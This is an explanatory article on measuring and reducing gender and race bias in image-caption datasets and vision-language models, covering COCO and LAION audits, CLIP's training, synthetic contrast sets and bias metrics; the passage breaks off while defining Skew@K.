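# Debiasing vision-language datasets with synthetic contrast sets: methods and limits

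## Image-caption data, the models trained on it, and the idea of a contrast set

A vision-language model handles images and text together, for example to match photographs to sentences, write captions, or answer questions about a picture. Developers train such models on image-caption datasets, which are large collections of pictures paired with text. Men and women, and people of different races, appear in these collections in unequal numbers and in different settings and jobs, and the models learn those associations. A synthetic contrast set is one proposed remedy. Researchers use an image generator to produce versions of a scene that differ only in the person, such as a man on a skateboard and a woman on the same skateboard in the same park. They then use these versions to test a model for bias or to retrain it. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, University of Oxford,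 2023) gave the method its name for image-caption data.

### Two kinds of image-caption data

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is the best-known dataset with captions that people wrote specifically for it. Its makers wanted photographs of several objects together in their natural surroundings, so they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of object categories, drawn from a list of 80 everyday ones. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote five captions for each photograph. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reports that the workers had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, and to leave out proper names, unimportant details and anything a person in the picture might say. None of the listed rules mentions gender. Each worker chose between "man", "woman" and "person", and researchers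 later inferred gender from those choices.

Web-scraped collections are far larger, and nobody wrote their captions for a dataset. LAION-400M holds about 400 million pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its text is the "alt text" that page authors attach to images. Its makers removed duplicates and pairs whose text did not seem to fit the image (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*). The later LAION-2B, with two billion pairs, was filtered using OpenAI's CLIP, which is itself a vision-language model (*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, 2023). Models trained on LAION-2B were therefore not trained on the pairs from it that CLIP had scored as a poor match.

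CLIP's own training data came from the web too. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) considered COCO too small, at roughly 100,000 training photographs, and gathered 400 million image-text pairs. They searched for text that contained any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The cap evens out the topics but doesn't balance who appears under each one.

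### How CLIP learns from pairs

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and both lists have the same length, so that the similarity of an image and a sentence is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Training runs in batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of that size allows more than a billion pairings of an image with a caption, of which only 32,768 are correct. The training procedure adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the correct pairings and lower that of all the others. For image *i* in a batch of *N* pairs, the quantity it tries to make small is

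loss(*i*) = −log [ exp(*t* · *s*(*i*, *i*)) / Σⱼ exp(*t* · *s*(*i*, *j*)) ]

Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, the sum is over all *N* captions in the batch, and *t* is a learned scale factor. A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and the total loss is the average of the two.

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict a caption's exact words, but this was slow. They switched to the easier task of picking out the right caption from a batch, which made learning about four times as efficient. However, the model can also do this task with easier clues, because any visible feature that helps distinguish a caption's picture from the others lowers the loss, even if it isn't part of what the words mean.

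In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) sampled 500 LAION images with "nurse" in the caption and found that 88.8% showed women. Over many batches, training on such data will move CLIP's embedding of "nurse" towards images of scrubs and hospital corridors. It will also move it towards images of women's faces, since a woman's face is a good clue to the caption for almost nine pictures in ten. CLIP encodes both what a nurse is and who nurses usually are in the same list of numbers.

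Other systems reuse that list. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, encodes its prompts with CLIP's text network, and the versions that Seshadri and colleagues tested drew every nurse as a woman for each of four prompts. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested six newer generators, including FLUX, Qwen and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and they also drew every nurse as a woman. But nurses are an extreme case and a poor guide to how generators depict women's jobs in general. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared images from four successive Stable Diffusion models with US workforce figures for 20 occupations. On average, the share of women in the images was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, and the gap was larger in the occupations that the study counts as female-coded.

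### Bias in the data and bias in the model

Dataset bias is a property of the pictures and captions, while model bias is a difference in a model's outputs that depends on the group a person appears to belong to. Radford and colleagues found an example of model bias when they had CLIP classify photographs of members of the US Congress using 300 occupation labels. At a probability threshold of 4%, the leading labels for both sexes were words such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

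For nurses, the 88.8% in the LAION sample is dataset bias and the 100% in Stable Diffusion's output is model bias. Seshadri and colleagues show that the gap between two such figures can overstate how much the model amplifies the bias, because captions tend to mention gender where it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the images of female mechanics had captions that explicitly indicated gender, against 30% of those of male mechanics. A prompt like "A photo of the face of a mechanic" doesn't indicate gender, so its output should be compared with training images whose captions don't either. Across the occupations they studied, the model seemed to amplify the imbalance by 12.57 percentage points on average. The figure fell to 4.35 when they kept only captions that had no gender words and were worded similarly to the prompts, and to 0.68 when they used the training captions themselves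 as prompts.

The model could therefore have learned most of what it does with gender from the data, and a much larger count supports this. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client", Girrbach and colleagues took the LAION-400M images that had the word in the caption and showed only men or only women, and computed the share that showed women. They also measured how much closer CLIP places each word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A linear fit predicting the second measure from the first explained between 57% and 71% of the variation, depending on which photographs they used to probe CLIP. For Stable Diffusion, the figure was about 64%. These are correlations across words, and they leave roughly a third of the variation unexplained. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with people who were not white.

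Balancing the training images does not help much if the imbalance enters through another component, as an experiment by Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) in *Bias Begets Bias* shows. They trained an image generator from scratch on balanced images, but gave it text embeddings in which "nurse" was closer to "woman" than to "man". The generator still depicted nurses mostly as women.

A dataset can be biased in how often it shows a group and in how it portrays that group. COCO has more than twice as many photographs of men as of women, by the usual labels. It also portrays them differently. Smith and colleagues found men over-represented in sports scenes and women in kitchens and bathrooms. Deleting photographs of men until the counts match would fix the first problem, but most of the people shown with skateboards would still be men.

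Researchers call a correlation like the one between men and skateboards spurious, meaning that a model can exploit it although neither thing defines the other. Ordinary statistics doesn't make this distinction, since any correlation that helps prediction is useful. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, take it from causal reasoning and call a feature spurious for a label if intervening on the feature would not affect whether the label applies. For example, the caption "a person riding a skateboard" stays true if a woman replaces the man, but becomes false if the skateboard is removed. A contrast set is an attempt to carry out such interventions.

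### Who counts as a man or a woman

All these figures rest on perceived gender, which is the gender that a viewer, a caption or a model assigns to a person in a picture. Nobody asked the people pictured, and their own gender may differ. For COCO, researchers usually infer perceived gender from the captions. Smith and colleagues searched each photograph's five captions for gendered words. They labelled the image female if the captions contained only feminine words, male if they contained only masculine words, and undefined if they contained both or neither. This rule seldom mislabels a photograph, but it discards many, including any that all five caption writers described with neutral words such as "person".

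Annotators can also label the pictures directly, as crowd workers did for gender in the occupation photographs that *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?* (2021) used to measure CLIP's bias. Web-scale datasets have too many pictures for this, so models label them and people check a sample. When Girrbach and colleagues checked 648 images, they found that the classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. Race was much less certain. Two human annotators agreed with each other barely more than they agreed with the classifier (a Cohen's kappa of 0.654 against 0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to label the output of a generator that itself depends on CLIP. This apparent circularity probably did little harm to their figures, because the labels matched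 the majority of seven human raters on 98% of a sample of 200 images.

Nearly all of this work uses only two genders. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction contributes to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets, but they see no way to avoid the restriction with current labels and models.

### Contrast sets in language research

The contrast set began as a way of testing language models. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) points out that ordinary test items come from the same collection as the training items and share its gaps. In one well-known dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur when the answer is yes. A model can learn to answer from such words alone and still score well.

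Gardner and colleagues propose contrast sets, which experts make by altering a test item slightly, so that the right answer typically changes. One item pairs photographs of dogs with a sentence saying that two similar chow dogs stand face to face. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", or "two" to "three", makes the true sentence false. The model passes only if it gets every member of the set right. Gardner and colleagues made such sets for ten datasets, which took one person about a week per 1,000 items. Models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25% in some cases. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a model fails but not that it has understood, because nobody can write out all the small changes that might cause it to fail.

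Kaushik and colleagues had done something similar a year earlier, for training as well as testing. They paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive ones, and positive ones as negative, without unnecessary changes. A neural network trained on original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly but only 55.7% of rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it reached 81.7% and 92.0% respectively, and a film's genre no longer helped to predict whether a review was positive. BERT, a stronger language model, lost less accuracy on the rewritten reviews when trained only on originals.

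In both projects the edit changes the right answer, whereas a gender swap usually leaves it the same. A model fails Gardner and colleagues' test when it misses a relevant difference, but it fails a gender swap when it responds to an irrelevant one. A closer precedent for gender swaps is therefore a 2018 technique by Lu and colleagues, which Kaushik and colleagues describe. It swapped every gendered word in a text and trained on both versions, so "the doctor ran because he is late" was paired with the same sentence using "she".

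### From sentences to images

Changing a word in a caption is quick, but replacing a person in a photograph used to require a skilled retoucher, and when Gardner and colleagues needed to change the image in an item, they looked for a similar photograph. This method does not work for bias, because two photographs of skateboarders differ in light, pose, clothes and background as well as in gender. Le, Lal and Howard (2023) conclude in *COCO-Counterfactuals* that proper pairs cannot be collected from existing images, because images vary too much even when their captions are identical, and that making pairs by hand would be too expensive.

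Diffusion models removed the obstacle. They are trained to estimate the random noise added to images in increasing amounts. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the embedding of a text prompt guiding each step. Diffusion alone does not produce matched pairs, however. Le and colleagues note that changing one word of a prompt, so that a child holds a toy instead of a remote control, may also change the child's face, clothes and surroundings. The generator therefore has to be constrained by an existing picture, and there are two common ways to do this.

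The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) distinguishes instruction-based editing, which takes a picture and a command such as "Remove the hat", from older methods, which needed a description of the finished image. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) trained the first instruction-based editor, InstructPix2Pix, on a large set of editing examples they generated with a language model and Stable Diffusion. An editor trained on such examples can inherit Stable Diffusion's depictions of men and women. In inpainting, the user masks a region and the model fills it with content that follows a prompt and fits the surroundings, leaving the pixels outside the mask unchanged.

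To measure bias in models, Smith and colleagues used InstructPix2Pix to edit COCO photographs that each show one person. They edited only the rectangle around the person, once to look like a man and once to look like a woman, and put each result back into the unedited scene. If a search for a caption without gendered words returns mostly men, the model may be biased, or the photographs of that activity may mostly show men. A set with both versions of every scene rules out the second explanation.

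The same images must meet a higher standard for retraining a model than for measuring its bias. For measurement, the two images in a pair must match in everything except the person, because any other difference could explain a change in the model's output. A flaw that both images share does less damage than a flaw in one. Retraining succeeds only if the new model treats people in real photographs more evenly and still does its job, and it can fail even when the edits look right. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) traces one such failure in text to editors who fall back on simple patterns and change only a few of the features that matter. The two uses also conflict. Gardner and colleagues deliberately kept their contrast sets out of training because a model trained on them can pick up new shortcuts, and its score on similar items is then a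 poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

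## Audits of the datasets: who appears, where and in what role

An audit of a dataset counts and classifies its contents without testing any model trained on them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, made an early one for gender in COCO. They inferred gender from the captions, kept the 66 kinds of object that often appear with people, and gave each object a score:

score(object) = photographs of the object with a man / photographs of the object with a man or a woman

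The audit left out photographs whose captions mentioned both men and women. The score, which is 0.5 for an even split, was above 0.5 for 86.6% of the objects, and more than 37% of the objects favoured one gender by over two to one. The audit also covered imSitu, a dataset that labels each photograph with an activity and the person doing it. Men were the majority in 64.6% of its activities, but a man was the cook in only 33% of the cooking photographs.

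Scores like these mix a group's overall share of the data with its association with particular objects. Men outnumber women in COCO so heavily that an object with no connection to gender would still score about 0.7, a ratio of more than two to one. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes representation bias from association bias. Representation bias is the gap between a group's share of the data and a target share chosen by the researcher. Association bias is the difference between how often something, such as an occupation, occurs with members of a group and how often it occurs with everyone else.

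### Men, women and topics in COCO

The usual figures for representation bias in COCO come from Smith and colleagues, who labelled photographs by the gendered words in their captions. Their list has 14 pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman" or "husband" and "wife". They labelled 30,541 of the 118,287 training photographs as male, 11,781 as female and 75,965 as undefined. Men account for 72% of the photographs labelled male or female. The undefined group includes photographs without people and those whose only gendered caption word, such as "guy", is not on the list.

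To find out what men and women were doing, Smith and colleagues sorted the labelled photographs by topic. They first replaced gendered words in the captions with neutral ones, so that "man" became "person". They then used a language model, RoBERTa, to turn each caption into an embedding, and averaged the five embeddings for each photograph. They grouped these averages into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and named each cluster from its most characteristic words. They then compared men's share of each cluster with their share of the whole set.

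Men were over-represented by 27.9 percentage points in skateboarding, 24.0 in ball sports and 19.7 in a cluster of people in suits and ties. Women were over-represented by 30.7 points in street scenes, many of which included umbrellas or fire hydrants, and by 16.9 in parks, 16.2 in kitchens and 14.0 in bathrooms. In other sports, men were over-represented by only 4.7 points in snow sports, and women were over-represented by 6.0 in tennis.

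The ranking of topics is clearer than the actual shares, because the baseline is uncertain. Kitchen scenes are about 56% male if the baseline is men's 72% share of labelled photographs, but only about 34% male if it is an even split. The even split seems more likely, because the 72% baseline would put men's share of skateboarding scenes at slightly more than 100%, which is impossible, and a heading in the appendix describes the numbers as deviations from gender parity.

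### Predicting gender with the person hidden

Clusters reveal only the associations that someone thinks to look for. A more general test is to hide the person in each image and train a classifier to predict their gender from what remains. If the classifier does better than chance, something in the rest of the image must be correlated with gender.

Smith and colleagues ran this test twice, once on images with every person covered by a black rectangle and once on the gender-neutral captions. They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The classifier gives each photograph a score for how likely it is to show a woman, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph of a woman scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph of a man. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a classifier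 that labelled every photograph "man" would be right about 70% of the time on COCO's validation photographs, while its AUC would be 50%.

The AUC was 63.4% for the images with people blacked out and 78.0% for the neutral captions. The second figure overstates how much the setting alone reveals about gender, because the caption writers could see the person, and replacing words like "woman" does not remove everything they noticed. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, "two women and two girls in makeup" becomes "two people and two children in makeup".

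The image figure, however, is probably too low. The same kind of classifier reached only 71.9% when the people were in full view, which is lower than the result for captions without any gendered words. A better classifier should detect more information about gender, and the one in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reached 93.4% on COCO with people visible and 70.8% with people behind rectangles. An AUC from this kind of test is best read as a lower bound on how much information about gender is present.

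### From average colour to pose

Meister and colleagues wanted to know which cues carry the information. They use "gender artifact" for any visual cue that correlates with the gender labels, that a classifier can learn, and that a human can make sense of. To isolate each cue, they stripped everything else from the photographs, then trained and tested a new classifier on what remained. These are their results for COCO:

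| What the classifier received | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4 |
| The person only, on a black background | 92.7 |
| The background, with the person's exact outline blacked out | 79.6 |
| A list of which of COCO's 80 object types are present | 75.4 |
| The person's silhouette, white on black | 74.8 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body, such as joints | 64.8 |
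| The photograph shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels | 59.2 |
| The average red, green and blue of the photograph | 58.0 |
| Pose alone, with the body points centred and set to one size | 58.0 |
| The size and position of a rectangle around the person | 58.0 |
| A list covering only 10 randomly chosen object types | 58.0 |
| The centre point of that rectangle | 51.5 |

The average colours differ because many photographs of men were taken on grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups, often of people with lighter skin. Women fill 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. The poses classified as male were small figures in action, while those classified as female were larger figures standing still. The objects that most strongly indicated a man were skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those that most strongly indicated a woman were hair driers, handbags and teddy bears.

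The tests do not separate the cues perfectly. The average colour includes the person's skin and clothes, not just the background. Blacking out a person's exact outline leaves their shape visible, which probably helps to explain why this version revealed more than the rectangle did. Even the rectangle shows how large the person was and where they stood. Shrinking the photographs to 28 by 28 pixels isolates the effect of colour better. At that size the AUC was 61.9% in colour but 51.9% in grey, so almost all the remaining information was in the colour.

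The cues also appear in OpenImages, another large collection of photographs. When Meister and colleagues repeated the tests there, average colour alone gave 59.1%. A classifier trained on COCO photographs with people covered by rectangles still reached 60.7% on OpenImages, and one trained on OpenImages in the same way reached 57.9% on COCO.

They conclude from these findings that removing gender artifacts from such datasets is largely infeasible. They argue that the cues are everywhere, so deleting some leaves others, and that models often need them. As a case study, they took an existing method that trains a network to erase the pixels that reveal gender. Background made up 76.8% of the pixels it removed, and on average it blanked out about a fifth of the background in each photograph. Losing that much would harm a system meant to recognise objects. They recommend building models that take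 group membership into account and reporting results separately for each group.

They examined only one erasing method closely, so their evidence does not prove that no method could work. Their objection is also specifically to deletion, so it does not apply to a contrast set, which keeps the skateboard and the grass.

### Who appears in web-scale data

Researchers who audit web-scraped collections either take a sample or let models do the labelling, and the results depend on which they choose.

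In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) hired crowd workers to label 35,347 people in a sample of Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images with alt text. Three workers labelled each person. For gender and race, they saw only the cropped figure, so that the surroundings could not influence them. Men made up 63.6% of the people and women 35.1%. The sample contained 13,651 White men and 823 Black women. The workers also described 42.8% of the women and 21% of the men as posing, and 5.1% of the women and 26.9% of the men as playing sport.

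Comparing the scraped collection with COCO does not show that scraping the web made the imbalance worse. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the scraped collection is more unbalanced, because its gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points, against 23.7 in an earlier hand-labelled audit of COCO. But that audit labelled 47.4% of people as men and 23.7% as women, leaving 29% as neither, which shrinks a gap measured in percentage points. As a ratio, COCO has 2.0 men for every woman and the scraped collection has 1.8. Lighter skin also outnumbers darker skin by more in COCO (about 7.5 to 1) than in the scraped collection (about 5 to 1).

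Girrbach and colleagues used models to label about 200 million people in 107.5 million images from LAION-400M. The models labeled 42% of these people as men and 35% as women. The rest were unclear or appeared in a crop with someone of another gender. About 28% were labeled White, roughly four times the share labeled Black, the next largest group. The classifier detected no clear sign of race for more than half.

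In the newest audit, *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million links from the cleaned version of LAION-5B that its makers released in 2024. They could download fewer than half of the images, in which they found 79,902 usable faces, and they ran two face classifiers on every face. The share of men was 57% to 61% with FairFace, depending on the part of the dataset, and above 70% with DeepFace. The sampling error is only about half a percentage point, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of classifier and would not shrink with a larger sample.

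Both classifiers labelled 50% to 60% of people as White, about twice the 28% for LAION-400M. Most of that difference comes from how the two audits treated unclear cases. White people are also more than half of those whom Girrbach and colleagues' classifier did not mark as unclear.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also found that women were over-represented among the young and men among the old, with the changeover at age 30 according to FairFace and 40 according to DeepFace. Balancing the number of men and women would not correct this, since the women would still be younger.

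### Crime, emotion, sex and hate

Other audits ask what role people appear in. Seshadri and colleagues did this for one occupation by counting nurses in LAION. Girrbach and colleagues found every LAION-400M image whose caption contained at least one of 63 crime-related words, and compared the people shown with those in the whole dataset. Men appeared in these images 57% more often than their overall share would predict, Black people 51% more often and people labelled Middle Eastern 206% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. Captions were also negative in tone more often for pictures of men (33%) than for pictures of women (21%).

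A caption that contains a crime word may belong to a picture of a victim, a police officer or an actor, so the word alone does not establish the person's role. The figures therefore measure how often groups appear next to words about crime, not how often the images depict them as criminals. This distinction may make little difference to a model that learns from co-occurrence, since CLIP's training associates the face with the caption either way.

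Audits of emotion have a different weakness. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used a third model to label facial expressions and found anger associated with men and happiness with women. That model labels only 66.4% of faces correctly on a standard test set. If it tends to label men's neutral faces as angry, the model's bias will appear in the audit as bias in the dataset. Garcia and colleagues' human labellers also described women as happy more often than men, which partly supports the finding. But they described men as neutral more often than women, and labelled very few people of either gender as angry, sad or afraid.

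Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) carried out the first audit of LAION-400M for sexual content in *Multimodal datasets*. They typed ordinary words into a search tool for the dataset and found that many words connected with women, including "aunty" and "mummy", returned pornographic images. The tool used CLIP to choose its results, so they also searched the captions directly to check whether the fault lay with CLIP or the dataset. Among entries with "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, in the caption, 34.1% had a sexual term in the caption or web address, compared with 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun".

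These percentages are rough. The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses, and if the search matched letters and not whole words, "hot" would also have picked up "photo" and "hotel". The dataset's own filter rated most of the "Desi" matches as unlikely to be explicit. Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter is unreliable, but it could equally mean that their word list is too broad. They also give no figure for a neutral word, so it is hard to tell how unusual the results for the three words are. The pornographic search results do show that the dataset contained such images.

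In a later study, *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The detector flagged 0.298% of the captions from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of those from the larger. Comparing the top of the smaller dataset's margin of error with the bottom of the larger's still gives an increase of about 12%. The researchers attribute the increase to scale, but they also mention that the makers of the larger dataset had relaxed the rule for how well a caption must fit its image, so size was not the only thing that changed. Filtering by image did not solve the problem, since 0.24% of the images that the dataset's filter rated safe still had captions that were probably hateful.

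### Why equal counts are not enough

The obvious remedy for an unbalanced dataset is to resample it, which means repeating some photographs or leaving some out until the numbers match. The numbers to match are those for association as well as for representation. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, write the condition as

p(attribute | group) = p(attribute)

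for every group and every attribute. If 5% of all photographs contain a skateboard, then 5% of the photographs of women and 5% of the photographs of men must contain one. Where this holds, knowing the attribute tells a model nothing about the group.

The difficulty lies in the words "every attribute". Take an invented dataset of 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, with labels for dogs and couches:

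| Photographs with | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 50 | 50 |
| A couch | 50 | 50 |
| A dog and a couch | 40 | 10 |
| A dog but no couch | 10 | 40 |
| A couch but no dog | 10 | 40 |
| Neither | 40 | 10 |
| A mostly green background (nobody labelled this) | 65 | 35 |

In a set of 200 photographs, dogs appear in the same share of the photographs of men as of women, and so do couches. An audit that checks one object at a time will therefore find no imbalance. But dogs and couches appear together in 40% of the photographs of men and 25% of all photographs. A model that answers "man" when it detects both objects or neither, and "woman" when it detects exactly one, will be right for 160 of the 200 photographs.

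This also happens in real data. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) found that in imSitu the activity "unloading" and the location "indoors" each skew male, but photographs of people unloading things indoors skew female. The men are mostly unloading packages outside, and the women are unloading laundry or dishes at home. Resampling to add more women to each category separately could make the combination skew even more female. In COCO, 78.8% of images have more than one labelled object, so many images could contain such combinations.

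One could resample the combinations too. This is easy in the invented dataset, because every combination includes some men and some women. COCO's 80 object types form 3,160 pairs and far more sets of three or more, and many of these combinations will occur with only one gender or not at all. Resampling can repeat a photograph of a woman with a particular set of objects, but it can't add one if the dataset has none.

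The last row of the table is a harder problem. Even if someone balanced every combination of dogs and couches, green backgrounds could still be more common for men, and nobody would know because no label records them. Hirota and colleagues point out that resampling by an attribute requires knowing which photographs have it. Resampling can therefore meet the condition only for labelled attributes, but Meister and colleagues' results suggest that much of the information about gender is in colours, poses and distances that datasets don't label.

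Labels can also miss indirect links. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of a dataset with equal numbers of male and female pilots. A model may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. They also tried balancing a list of such intermediate concepts, but each one adds a constraint, and the constraints can conflict.

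Hirota and colleagues instead generate the missing images. If every scene appears once with a man and once with a woman, everything outside the edited area occurs equally often with both, including the green background, the dog with the couch, and any cue that no one has thought to list. This does not hold for what the generator draws inside the edited area, such as clothes and expressions.

### Cues that a model may not use

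Every audit described here measures what a model could learn from the data, not whether a particular model does learn it. Meister and colleagues note that finding an artifact does not show that a model relies on it or that it does any harm. Their classifiers were trained only to predict gender, and had to use average colour or pose because all other information had been removed from the images. A captioning model has a different task and receives the whole photograph, so it may not rely on the same cues.

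When the person is clearly visible, the background hardly improves the prediction. In their table, a classifier given only the person reaches an AUC of 92.7%, and adding the background raises this by just 0.7 points, even though the background alone, with the person's outline blacked out, gives 79.6%. The background may matter much more when the person is small or turned away, or when the model has to name a partly hidden object.

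The size of an imbalance does not predict the size of its effect. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues report from earlier work on recognising facial expressions that unequal numbers of men and women had only a modest effect on the trained models, while stereotyped links between gender and expression had a large one. Girrbach and colleagues found a close correlation between LAION-400M and CLIP, but it concerns averages over thousands of words, so we cannot tell from it whether CLIP responds to the person or the skateboard in a single photograph of a skateboarder.

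## Tests of models on real photographs, and why the scores mislead

The most direct way to find out what a model has learned from such data is to run it on photographs of people and compare its outputs for men and women. Researchers have done this for classification, captioning and image search, and found real errors. But most of the scores mix a model's response to the person with its response to the scene, and a random ranking would do no better on some of them.

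### Classifiers that exaggerate the data

Zhao and colleagues, whose audit found most COCO objects more often with men, also tested what models do with such imbalances. They trained one model to list the objects in COCO photographs and another to name the activity in imSitu photographs. Both models also had to predict whether the person was a man or a woman. For each object or activity, the researchers took the gender that appeared with it more often in the training labels and computed

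amplification = that gender's share in the model's predictions − its share in the training labels

Each model was tested on new photographs from the same collection it was trained on, so an accurate model should have an amplification of about 0. Women were the cooks in 66% of imSitu's training photographs of cooking, but the model predicted a woman in 84% of the new ones, an amplification of 0.18. Average amplification was much smaller, at 0.050 for imSitu's activities and 0.036 for COCO's objects. It was 0.081 for COCO objects that appeared with one gender more than 70% of the time.

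A model can exaggerate an imbalance by making the best guess for each image. If two thirds of cooks are women and the cook's face is hidden, the best guess is always "woman", so the model will predict only women. Zhao and colleagues reduced the effect by adjusting the predictions for the whole test set until the shares of women and men were closer to those in the training labels. This cut the average amplification in COCO by 47.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. But it only brings the predictions back toward the imbalance in the training data, where two thirds of the cooks are women.

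### Captioners that guess from the scene

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, studied where such guesses come from. They fine-tuned a captioning model on COCO photographs with about three men for every woman, then checked the gendered words in its captions. The model gave the wrong gender in 34.1% of captions for photographs of women and 4.2% for photographs of men. It gave the right gender in 46.3% and 75.1%, respectively, and used neutral words in the rest.

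The captioner gave the wrong gender in 30% of photographs with umbrellas and 28% of those with kitchens, but in 2.8% of those with skateboards and 1.7% of those with ties. Nearly everyone with a skateboard or a tie in COCO is a man, so guessing "man" gives a low error rate even if the captioner is no better at recognizing gender in those photographs. Error rates therefore depend on the proportion of men and women in the test set. The same captioner was wrong for 12.8% of photographs with the usual mix of men and women, and for 19.3% in a set of 500 men and 500 women.

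Burns and colleagues tested which part of a photograph the captioner relied on by dividing the photograph into a 10-by-10 grid, blanking out one cell at a time, and recording how far the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. The cell that mattered most was on the person in only 42.8% of cases, compared with 21.3% for a point chosen at random. When that cell was elsewhere, it was more often on an umbrella, bench or suitcase for captions about women, and on a truck, couch or pizza for captions about men.

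Training the captioning model on as many women as men hardly helped, and 33.8% of its captions for women were still wrong. Burns and colleagues reduced that share to 13.0% by adding two terms to the training objective. One penalised any preference between "man" and "woman" when the person was blanked out, and the other rewarded a confident choice when the person was visible. Part of the improvement came from the new model using neutral words more often.

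### Ratio, leakage and LIC

Blanking out the person is also the basis of a common measure for classifiers and captioners. The man-to-woman ratio is

*r* = masked photographs in which the model predicts a man / masked photographs in which it predicts a woman

When the person is hidden, a model with no gender preference would have a ratio *r* of 1. In Burns and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary captioner had a ratio above 3.45, and the improved one had a ratio of 1.98. Hirota and colleagues report the larger of *r* and 1/*r*, so a preference for either gender gives a number above 1.

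Leakage measures how much a model's outputs reveal about gender compared with the true labels. Researchers train a second classifier to guess the person's gender from a list of the objects in the photograph. For a set of *n* photographs, its score is

*A* = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*y*) · [1 if the guess is right, 0 if it is wrong]

where *y* is the list of objects for one photograph and *f*(*y*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct gender. They compute *A* once for the lists that the model predicts and once for the true lists, and

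leakage = *A*(model's lists) − *A*(true lists)

If a model adds ties that are not there to photographs of men, its lists reveal more about gender than the true ones, and leakage rises. LIC applies the same calculation to captions, with *y* standing for a caption by the model or by a person. Hirota and colleagues obtained these scores for ordinary models trained on COCO, with leakage and LIC in percentage points:

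| Model | Task | Man-to-woman ratio | Leakage or LIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Swin-T | Classification | 4.0 | 14.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Classification | 4.6 | 18.2 |
| ClipCap | Captioning | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| BLIP-2 | Captioning | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Transformer | Captioning | 4.7 | 4.7 |

ConvNeXt-B was the most accurate of the three classifiers but also had the highest leakage, so a more accurate model is not necessarily less biased.

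Neither kind of score is easy to interpret. Men outnumber women by 2.3 to 1 in the COCO test photographs, so a model that ignored the scene and guessed each gender at that rate would have a ratio of 2.3, close to ClipCap's 2.5. A model with strong stereotypes can also have a ratio of 1, for example if it predicts a man for every skateboard and a woman for every kitchen in a test set with as many skateboards as kitchens. Since leakage is measured against the true labels, a leakage score of 0 means only that the model adds nothing to the associations already in the data.

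### Bias@K and MaxSkew@K

Tests of image search start from a query that does not mention gender, such as "a person riding a skateboard", and count the men and women among the first *K* results. If *M* of these photographs show men and *W* show women, the bias for query *q* is

δ(*q*) = (*M* − *W*) / (*M* + *W*)

or 0 if no result has a gender label. Bias@K is the average of δ(*q*) over all queries. It runs from −1, when every labelled result shows women, to 1, when every one shows men.

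Skew@K compares a group's share of the results with a share that the researcher considers fair:

Skew@K(group) = ln(group's share of the top *K* / group's desired share)

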